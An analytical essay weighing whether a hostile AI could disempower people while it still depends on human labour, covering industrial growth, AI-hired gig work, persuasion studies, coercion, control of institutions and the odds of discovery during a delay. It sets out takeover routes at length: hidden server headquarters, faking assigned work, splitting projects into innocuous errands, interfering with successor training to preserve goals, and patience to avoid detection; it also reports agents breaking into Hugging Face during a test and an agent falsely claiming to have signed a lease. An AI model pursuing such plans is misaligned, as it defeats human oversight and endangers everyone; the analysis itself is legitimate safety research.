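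The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and materials take time to process and move. After accounting for this, Binder finds minimum doubling times of ten days to a month for all the designs he considers. Some of the technology isn't yet produced at large scale, and he allows for decades of engineering progress, which an AI would have to speed up or wait for. He also says that robots and chips might be slower to reproduce than solar panels, because making them takes many more steps. His result therefore shows that energy needn't prevent doubling within weeks, but it doesn't show that a whole industry could double that fast.

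Existing solar power may also be a worse starting point than Binder assumes. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) estimates that solar power with enough batteries to balance supply and demand returns only 2.9 to 6.8 times the energy that goes into it. If the system lasts 25 years, it would take about four to nine years to produce as much energy as went into it. An economy that ran only on such systems would need at least about 2.5 to 6 years to double. The comparison is rough because the two studies count energy differently, and an AI could reduce the need for batteries by running factories mainly in daylight. Still, batteries clearly matter, and Binder agreed when a reader objected that the four hours of storage in his first paper were far too little.

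### Whether resources or laws would stop it

Minerals would probably not run out soon enough to prevent the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would have little effect on growth. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy ten times the size would need about ten times as much, from much poorer ores. Binder estimates that mining each tonne would then take 3.3 times as much equipment. Aluminium, which is plentiful, could replace copper in most wiring. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold. The lightweight solar system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five to six times the power the world uses now, though other designs might avoid caesium.

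Heat sets a firmer limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet has to get hotter to radiate more of it into space. In the model in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Earth's surface would boil after about 14 doublings of today's energy use, or 14 years at one doubling a year. Most living things would die long before then. Solar power largely avoids the problem because it uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But an industrial base could outgrow human control many doublings before it reached this limit.

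It is less clear who would want so much industry. Another of Binder's readers doubted that anyone would buy a car every other day, and argued that as long as humans remain in control, production can't grow faster than their desire for more things. Others replied that countries in an arms race can use any amount of production. An AI building an industry for itself wouldn't need customers.

Governments could also forbid an industrial explosion. Binder thinks that laws would delay one but that stopping it everywhere would be very hard, because if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer and better armed within a few years. That is a strong incentive, but countries don't always do whatever would make them richest, and he doesn't estimate the odds. A podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), drew a similar criticism from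 the person who shared it on a discussion forum, who thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder also answers the objection that robots won't be able to do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is convincing as an argument about growth, provided that people can move to the remaining tasks and learn to do them. But even after growing 20-fold, the economy would still stop if those people stopped working. People would notice the growth years before they could be sure whether doing the last few jobs still protected them from disempowerment.

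### When AI might become self-sufficient

Cotra and Lee are among the few people who have estimated when self-sufficiency itself might arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and that it could happen much sooner. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, though he says it is hard to put a number on.

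Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the important abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Binder's model takes about eight years to reach hundreds of millions, starting from machines that can already do every job. That is faster, but not by nearly enough to explain the 40-year difference between them. Lee's own figures imply that most of his 50 years would pass before anyone had a good enough prototype.

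Cotra's forecast leaves much less time for this. If Binder's transition is about right, robots would have to be able to do every job by around 2032 for there to be 20 million of them by 2036, and nobody knows whether 20 million would be enough. She expects companies to automate factories while AI is still improving, so the growth would start earlier. She also allows that superintelligent AIs might invent a faster route than robots.

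In the interview, she asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate robot production, as people do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies. Starting from 16,000 robots in 2025, production would reach 100 million a year in about 2038 if it doubled every year, or in early 2032 if it doubled every six months. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way. He said it was much harder to predict when robots would be reliable enough to be worth buying, and that can't be predicted from a production trend.

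Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots companies make each year. She would also watch whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small changes in their surroundings. If these robots made no progress in the next few years, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and generating power, she would expect self-sufficiency to come later.

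Lee watches humanoids in particular, and would look at their cost and ease of repair as well as their numbers. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He could imagine humanoids doing all of the work after a decade or so if they took over a growing share of ordinary jobs.

The production figures for 2025 don't yet favour either of them. Humanoid numbers are growing fast enough to fit Cotra's expectations, but sales for research and marketing are weak evidence of whether the robots do enough useful work to justify their cost. Denain and Rivière have published a set of forecasting questions on robotics with the prediction platform Metaculus, which should make it easier to see whose expectations prove correct. The most informative number might be how many customers buy a second batch after a year of paying for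 repairs.

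## Acting through people before robots are ready

While robots remain scarce, an AI can get people to do physical work. About five billion people of working age have the manual dexterity that robot makers are still trying to match, and many of them already take instructions from strangers over the internet for money. If enough of them worked for an AI, knowingly or not, it wouldn't need robots to take over, though it would still need robots to survive without people.

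### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky sets out the best-known version of this reply in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines a great many cooperating AIs, each able to do only what a capable person could do from a computer at home, whereas Bostrom's takeover stories gave the AI abilities far beyond any human's. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that his AIs want to overthrow humanity.

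His numbers come from an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing power such an AI would need. He supposes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The company that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year with the same amount of computing it used for training. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies onto each one. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be only about 30 million at first, which would still be a large number of opponents.

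Karnofsky asks readers to imagine this many skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, which seems right. But those people would have their own farms and power stations, whereas the AIs would run in data centres that their opponents maintained.

He accepts that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs. They would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers without interference. Human allies could buy or rent it, so that it was legally in human hands and the authorities had little reason to look inside. AIs already working at a company might instead fake their assigned work while using its servers for their own plans. If governments eventually noticed the headquarters, the AIs might have enough weapons and human allies there that governments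 would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

Allowing only a few AIs to run wouldn't remove the danger either. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" because a single escaped AI could rent computers and copy itself.

A headquarters protects the AIs from being switched off, but they would still have to buy electricity, spare parts and chips from firms staffed by people. Those firms would treat the headquarters like any other customer while its purpose was secret, but might stop supplying it once the AIs attacked. The argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that quietly accumulate money and allies over a long period than for AIs that fight an open war after their spare parts run out.

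It also depends on AIs cooperating across many companies, including the AIs that people would use to defend themselves. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents makes large-scale cooperation more plausible, but those agents all came from one company and were taking the same test.

### Paid work

The simplest way to get someone to do something is to pay them. An AI would need money, a way to transfer it and a way to check the work. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026 and claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

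*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 RentAHuman listings from that month. About a third were posted through channels built for software rather than the ordinary web page, although a person may have been behind any of them. The median pay was $25 and the median listing had 29 applicants, so plenty of people were willing to work. There was much less evidence that they finished any jobs. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying the site for two days and earning nothing.

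The market still looked small at the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 779 listings that advertised a real task. Nearly all came from RentAHuman, and a rival site listed no jobs. Almost half of the 779 required physical action, and more than half had already been cancelled. Only 72 carried a label saying that an agent or bot had posted them, under 20 names, and nobody had verified the labels.

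Of those 72 listings, 75% called for physical action and 57% for photographs as proof, compared with 45% and 35% of the listings labelled human. With so few posters, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, an employer that can't visit the site has to rely on whatever evidence the worker sends, and a photograph of a repaired pump doesn't show whether the repair will last.

A shop in San Francisco is a better test of ordinary employment. The company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after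 trouble with a website's country menu, and claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary.

Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). The AI can manage people because a company provides it with a legal identity and a bank account. RentAHuman's own profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions a similar trial with an AI-managed laundromat. A hostile AI would need a company or person to provide the same things, and would lose its workforce if a bank froze the account.

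### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade people may get help that they wouldn't give for money. The strongest evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved opinions by about 8 points. The AI systems moved them by almost 5 points more.

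The AI also persuaded people to give more real money to charity than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than coached debaters. An AI that had to speak to its recruits aloud might lose some of its advantage in the same way.

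The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI could keep talking to its recruits, but it would first have to reach them, and many people don't answer messages from strangers.

Participants in these experiments risked nothing worse than losing a pound. Persuading someone to change their view of a tax is very different from persuading a power engineer to help a machine overthrow the government. But an AI could ask millions of people and work with whoever agreed. It could also be honest with some of them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might tell people that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its early helpers better.

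### Deception and coercion

People may also help without knowing what they are helping with. An AI could divide a project into errands that look harmless separately, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that marketplaces need filters that check combinations of tasks. Workers may not even know their employer is an AI. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 task posters in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

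Deception works best for small jobs. Someone can deliver a parcel without knowing why, but the thousands of people who build a chip factory know what they are building. An AI might be able to mislead them about who owns the factory or what its chips are for. To keep that up for years, it would also have to deceive auditors, journalists and disgruntled former employees.

Coercion requires a threat the victim believes and a way to check that they obeyed. Karnofsky imagines AIs threatening a few people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Threats are much less suitable for a large workforce, because each victim has a reason to go to the police or another government, and skilled workers can do a bad job without anyone noticing. If only one technician understands a machine, the AI can't easily tell whether a repair is taking three weeks because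 the fault is difficult or because the technician hopes the AI will lose.

### Control of institutions

Governments, armies and companies already have staff who follow instructions. An AI that controlled a ministry would not have to recruit lineworkers one by one, because they would keep working for the same employer. It would need someone in office who obeyed it, or officials who trusted its advice enough to stop checking it. This could fail if officials discovered that the AI was giving the orders and the army or the courts refused to carry them out.

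*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* tells a three-step story that relies on this kind of control. First, the AI takes over one country, perhaps by secretly advising a politician who wins an election, running a system of electronic government, or staging a military coup. The essay says that people are unlikely to put an AI directly in charge of nuclear weapons, because those who control them are very cautious, but that the AI would probably acquire them along with the country.

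Next, the AI has robots build more robots there, using humanoids to operate machines designed for people. The author expects chip factories to be the hardest part. Finally, the AI attacks the other countries with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms, killing most people.

The AI doesn't take over every country at once because each has a different political system. A secret adviser might work in a dictatorship while a democracy would need a popular puppet, and coordinating these approaches would be hard. But stopping at one country gives other AIs time to take over other countries, which could leave several rival AI powers.

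The author worries about the second step, because other countries could see the robot industry being built and attack it. In the story, the AI builds underground and uses hacking to delay its rivals, but the author admits that the industry would be hard to hide because it has to grow to about the size of the whole world economy.

In the story, this takes roughly a year, which looks much too short. A country with a twentieth of the world's industry would have to double that industry more than four times. At Forethought's rate of one doubling a year, that would take over four years, and Binder's work suggests that the first doubling would be slower. Underground factories would also have no sunlight and would give off a lot of heat.

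However, people could see the industrial build-up without recognising it as an AI takeover. Many governments want more data centres and robot factories, so the first few years might look like a successful industrial policy. Rivals might attack a country whose industry had grown tenfold, regardless of who they thought was running it, but by then the country would be much better armed.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

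An AI that controlled a workforce would still have to get skilled work out of it. Forethought describes a stage it calls AI-directed human labour, in which manual workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI watches each person work, tells them what to do next, and uses the recordings to improve the whole factory. It can also coordinate people in many places and change the plan as soon as someone falls behind. This stage requires better AI but not better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories.

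It estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three sources:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch |

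The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. They probably overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they have better workers. Top firms also tend to have better machines, which an earpiece can't supply, and twice as many workers would need more machines and materials. If each factor were only 1.5, output would rise by a factor of 3.4.

Even that would matter a lot to an AI trying to depend on fewer people. If 30 million people support today's AI systems, a workforce three times as productive could do the same work with 10 million, without any additional robots. The number would fall less in jobs that mainly require someone to be on call in the right place, like the job of Lee's worker at the Chilean mine.

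In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need to act through. Cotra suggests a thousand unskilled people, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but he leaves open whether people would accept it and hopes they wouldn't.

Delivery drivers and warehouse workers already follow software's instructions for most of a shift, and PYMNTS reports that Luna monitors its staff at work. But these people have wages, legal rights and the option to leave, so their willingness to take directions from a program is weak evidence about whether they would keep working for one that had seized power.

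#### How well novices follow an AI's instructions

It is also unclear how much skill an AI can pass on this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose who could use the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet.

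Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

People with AI help did tend to get further. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The participants who used AI thought less of its help at the end than near the beginning.

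The models were from mid-2025 and answered questions instead of giving orders, so the novices had to work out what to ask and when to send a photograph. An AI that watched continuously might have noticed mistakes that the novices didn't recognize.

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of something closer to this in a Harvard cleanroom, where researchers make microscopic devices with methods similar to those used to make chips. Novices wore goggles that sent video to a group of AI agents. The agents worked out which step the wearer had reached, compared it with the written procedure and recordings of experts, and displayed the next instruction or a correction. With this help, novices etched a wafer as productively as a typical experienced user. In another task, they made a film of the right thickness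 on their first attempt. Novices with only the manual often failed to finish.

This matters to Lee's argument about tacit knowledge because it suggests that companies can record some of what skilled workers know and pass it on through goggles. However, the researchers were testing their own system on set procedures, with expert recordings to draw on. An AI that had already lost the experts would have no one to record. Following instructions on a working machine is also much easier than finding out why a broken one has stopped, which Lee thinks is the main reason chip factories need people.

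Real workplaces would make this harder. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, notes that factory workers wear gloves and protective equipment and work around dust and oil, that connections drop, and that written procedures go out of date. Laboratory and field scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) were reluctant to use AI for physical work because one mistake could ruin an experiment that had taken a lot of time and money to set up. One described a single operation that took about 16 hours. An AI in charge could overrule the scientists, but mistakes would still set back its work.

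### Witnesses, strikes and governments

Anyone who works for an AI might report its plan. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. With 100 people, the chance that it stays secret is 37%. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. A conspiracy on the scale of today's chip industry would therefore be almost impossible to keep secret if the workers knew its purpose.

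Most of the people helping an AI take over wouldn't know it, because they would be doing their normal jobs for their normal employers. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly behave until they see a chance to win together and then quickly start fighting. The comparison seems fair, though governments have often spotted plots in time, and an AI that employs people leaves payments and messages for investigators to find.

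Simple precautions could catch the crudest attempts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules that would have flagged 52 of the 303 RentAHuman listings they studied as possible abuse, with only one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time.

Workers could also strike, which would be a powerful threat against an AI that needed tens of millions of them. But a general strike in the power industry would hurt hospitals and homes as well as data centres. Disconnecting only the data centres would do less harm and require far fewer people, but they would still have to organise. If the AI used cameras and earpieces to direct workers and make them more productive, it would also see and hear them organising, which would make it harder for them to resist.

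Workers might resist quietly by leaving a bolt loose or taking an extra hour over a repair. People under occupation have often done this, and an AI without robots would have trouble inspecting everything. It could ask one worker to check another's repair, but this would work only if the two weren't colluding.

Governments have much stronger tools. They can freeze bank accounts, arrest an AI's human allies, and cut off or bomb a data centre. But they need to know what to target, so the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario spread across several headquarters and hide behind human owners. Governments may also hesitate while the AI's intentions are unclear and its services are profitable. If an AI already controlled one government, that country's police would protect it, and other countries would have to risk war to stop it.

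Rival AIs might help defend people. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power fails if the AIs have more in common with one another than with us and decide to cooperate. That is a real possibility, but it is an assumption about AIs' goals that he doesn't argue for in the essay.

### As fewer people are needed

These objections weaken as the number of people an AI needs falls. The table uses 30 million for Cotra's guess of tens of millions today. In this hypothetical, the AI pays each person a million dollars a year, and each person knows the plan and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it.

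| People needed | Share of working-age people | Yearly pay | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 170 | $30 trillion | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | $1 trillion | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $100 billion | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | $10 billion | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 million | $1 billion | 90% |

The probabilities are only illustrative, since people who join a plot for a million dollars differ from people in general, and one arrest can lead to many. But the change is large under almost any similar assumptions. An AI that needs 30 million people has to keep most of an existing society running and find a way to stay in charge of it. One that needs a thousand could pay them lavishly, house them in one place and watch all of them. It could also recruit selectively, because even very unusual views have a few thousand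 supporters somewhere in the world.

The AI would need people who are skilled as well as willing. A thousand enthusiasts could not replace the staff of a chip factory today, so the AI would still depend on engineers who might refuse. An engineer whom nobody can replace could also demand changes or halt the factory. Cotra therefore asks whether the remaining workers need their own expertise or whether the AI can direct them. The more it can direct them, the less bargaining power each one has, because someone who only follows instructions through an earpiece could be replaced the next day. The time it takes to train a replacement would therefore be worth tracking, along with the number of workers the AI needs.

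## What a delay would change

An AI that depends on millions of workers can't kill them all without shutting itself down. Those who accept this disagree about how much safety it provides. The most hopeful think that years of dependence would give people time to discover a hostile AI and correct or replace it. Others expect such an AI to behave well and wait while companies build the robots it needs. Still others think people could lose control without any AI planning it, by handing over decisions long before machines can do the physical work.

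### Dependence as protection

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, diseases or greenhouse gases, not whether it would want to.

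An AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, because people live in so many places that some would survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. A combination of diseases might come closer, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get factories to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without international monitors finding out.

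Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without support because finding and killing the survivors would take more work after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as saying that once enough people had died in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

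To cause human extinction, an AI would have to last only until the final survivors were dead, which is a lower standard than Cotra's self-sufficiency. The gap makes extinction harder to achieve, but an AI that failed to cause it could still kill billions of people.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period it chose. One commenter objected that this changes the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The objection is fair, but that limit also means the study gives no reason to think the gap would delay disempowerment.

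The Dutch example is less one-sided than the reply suggests. The Dutch army had already been fighting for several days, and the occupiers still needed Dutch workers, who sometimes went on strike. But it was foreign armies, rather than strikes, that ended the occupation five years later, and there would be no foreign armies after a worldwide takeover.

The critic who debated Byrnes about scavenged chips and robots makes a better case for delay. He accepts that AIs could eventually take over by using human industry until people had fully automated it. But he thinks this would take time, and that meanwhile copies of an AI outside the main AI companies' data centres couldn't do much. People trying to prevent a takeover could then concentrate on a few places.

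A long plan also gives an AI more chances to get caught. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 93% of attempts to break the rules. An AI that could keep trying without consequences would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts. If people switched it off after its first failure, its chance of getting through would be only 7%, and a plan that required two successes would work about one time in 200. Safeguards that look weak against an ordinary hacker, who can keep trying, may be quite good against an AI that has to stay trusted for years.

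All of this assumes that people can switch the AI off. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could break into nearly every computer system within days or weeks and run copies of itself all over the world. Stopping an AI that had spread this way might require shutting down large parts of the internet, according to Vox. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined that option along with two others, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue one. The pulse and the internet shutdown would hurt the people they were meant to protect, so governments would probably hesitate to use them.

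Governments might not know whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible before other countries could respond together. An AI that gained influence slowly, with no attack to investigate, would be even harder to identify.

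### Whether an AI can afford to wait

Cotra and Binder both expect companies to close the gap for ordinary commercial reasons. If they are right, a hostile AI would only have to avoid getting caught while people built the industry it needed, rather than build that industry itself in secret.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she expects regulation and institutional caution to add no more than a couple of years, because the companies that make AI and chips are keen on new technology and face less regulation than firms that sell to consumers. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over that work itself. Older AI systems would also be doing much of the work by the time AI gained the last necessary skills, so companies could quickly replace them with newer ones.

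Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He says a few extra years of adoption hardly matter compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all human mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects somebody to automate the last few jobs before the economy runs short of people to do them.

A delay of a few years may be a small part of Binder's forecast, but it could matter a great deal to people trying to prevent a takeover. During that time, AI would already be very capable but would still depend on people. Researchers could study the real systems, and governments would have less reason to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

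Byrnes asked his critic why an AI couldn't become a dictator as Stalin did, with ordinary human intelligence and charm. The critic replied that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post in the party, made alliances and broke them when it suited him, and did not have to build a civilisation from nothing. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to look much like this. He and Cotra therefore agree more than they first appear to, and their main difference is that he thinks waiting would be dangerous for the AI.

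#### What makes waiting costly

The most obvious danger for the AI is discovery. A hostile AI has to behave well in every copy, including copies under stress or in unplanned situations. If 100,000 copies each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something revealing, there would be a slip about every ten days. People might dismiss one slip as an ordinary error, but dozens of similar ones would be harder to dismiss. Researchers would also be improving their methods for examining these systems' internal workings.

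The AI's developer might also replace it. AI companies release new models often, and a successor trained differently could have different aims. Suppose a company replaces its model once a year, and each new model has an 80% chance of keeping the hostile aim of the one before. The aim would then have about a 33% chance of surviving five replacements. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act early or to interfere with the training of its successors, which would be easier if AIs did most of the research. If interference raised the chance of keeping the aim from 80% to 99% per replacement, the chance of it surviving all five would rise to about 95%.

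A hostile superintelligence might not wait for robots if it expected a rival within months, because the rival might take over first. One company's AI can't know what a competitor's is planning, and whichever acts first may be able to stop the rest. Byrnes thinks one of the first things a hostile superintelligence would have people do is prevent anyone from building another.

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that using trustworthy AIs to catch a hostile one would often fail. Attacking can be easier than defending, and people might not trust the good AIs enough to give them the resources and freedom they needed. That would make waiting safer for a hostile AI, but wouldn't protect it from a rival that acts without human permission.

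#### What makes waiting cheap

An AI doesn't age, and someone can store a copy of it indefinitely. If it cares about what happens over millions of years, a ten-year delay matters very little to it, and waiting may greatly improve its chances of success. In the meantime, people would build more chips and robots, give AIs more authority, and perhaps let them do the research intended to catch dangerous AIs.

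The AI also wouldn't have to do anything suspicious while it waited. A hostile AI and a harmless one would both run the factory well, so extra years of watching the AI work would reveal little about which kind it was. This is the most serious problem with relying on delay. To find out, people would have to examine how the AI works inside, or test it in situations where it believed it could get away with misbehaving.

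An AI with short-term aims would have less reason to wait. If it cared only about finishing its current task, a takeover ten years later would be useless to it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so in the middle of a test, so they don't seem to have been patient. But this is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because patient ones would not have drawn attention to themselves.

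Even a patient AI might take over while it still needed people. Every year before it took control would carry some risk of discovery, replacement or defeat by a rival, so it would want to secure control as early as it safely could, then take its time building robots. The Existential Risk Observatory says in a comment on its own article that there is "no hurry", since an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, but that applies only after the AI has taken control.

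### Losing control while people still do the work

Disempowerment may not involve a plot that people could discover during a delay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even if each AI did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power.

The researchers argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. They think it matters more that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and carry out orders. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who may refuse to shoot. If AI can fill these roles instead, governments and companies lose much of their reason to care what people want.

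Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of that output. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI did that work, they would lose their wages and most of their influence over what the economy produces, unless somebody redistributed the profits. They might still live well, at least for a time. But factories and investors would increasingly serve other AI-run businesses.

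Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would protect people's living standards but make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to their citizens. Binder makes the same comparison and warns that full automation could put every state in that position.

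People might notice that they are being disempowered and still find it hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and countries face the same pressure from military rivals. The winners can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. AI systems that write the news and keep people company would also affect what people think about these changes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

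#### Whether physical work would preserve people's influence

This argument might seem to support the hopeful view of the gap. If institutions serve people because they need them, people should keep some influence for as long as robots can't fix power lines. Manual workers might gain influence at first. In Binder's account of an industrial boom, investors compete for construction workers, and factories may employ more people than before until there are enough robots. Those workers would earn good wages and could threaten to strike.

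Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about both mental and physical work, but the gap protects only physical work. An electrician can refuse to repair a line, but she doesn't decide which data centre the line will supply or what the AI there will do. Workers in the past turned their ability to strike into lasting rights through unions, parties, newspapers and courts, where people did the thinking. If AIs did most of that thinking, workers could still stop the machines, but they would be less likely to agree on demands or find out whether those demands had been met.

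The gap would therefore slow gradual disempowerment without preventing it. It would probably help most where the people doing physical work also had the knowledge and legal right to overrule the AI, and least where they only carried out its instructions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI systems will run more and more of society without interruption or challenge. The criticism is reasonable, because people already sue AI companies, vote on technology and strike over automation, and visible job losses would probably lead to more of this. Resistance is still possible when competition makes it expensive, and countries have sometimes accepted large economic costs for other reasons.

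People could also regain influence after losing some of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI doesn't necessarily cause either loss. By this definition, people who still ran the power stations might have given up most decisions without yet being permanently disempowered, because they could still force a change by cutting the power. But cutting it would do more harm each year, as hospitals, payments and food deliveries came to rely on the same AI systems.

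### A toy model of delay

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Imagine that a hostile AI is waiting for robots and that people discover and correct it at a rate of 30% a year. The chance that they catch it within a given number of years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.3 × years)

This gives 26% after one year instead of 30%, because the rate applies only to the shrinking share of cases in which people haven't yet caught the AI.

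Now suppose that the rate halves each year as people rely more on AI. Investigators use AI tools to search for the problem, fewer people understand the systems, and switching them off does more damage. The formula becomes:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.433 × (1 − 0.5^years))

Over any length of time, the falling rate can add up to at most 0.433, which is the starting rate divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

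| Length of the delay | Chance of catching the AI at a steady rate | Chance if the rate halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 19% |
| 2 years | 45% | 28% |
| 5 years | 78% | 34% |
| 10 years | 95% | 35% |
| 20 years | More than 99% | 35% |

A delay helps only while people can still act. If the rate of discovery stays constant, a long enough delay makes discovery almost certain. If the rate halves each year, the chance of discovery never passes about 35%, and extending the delay from five years to ten adds less than one percentage point.

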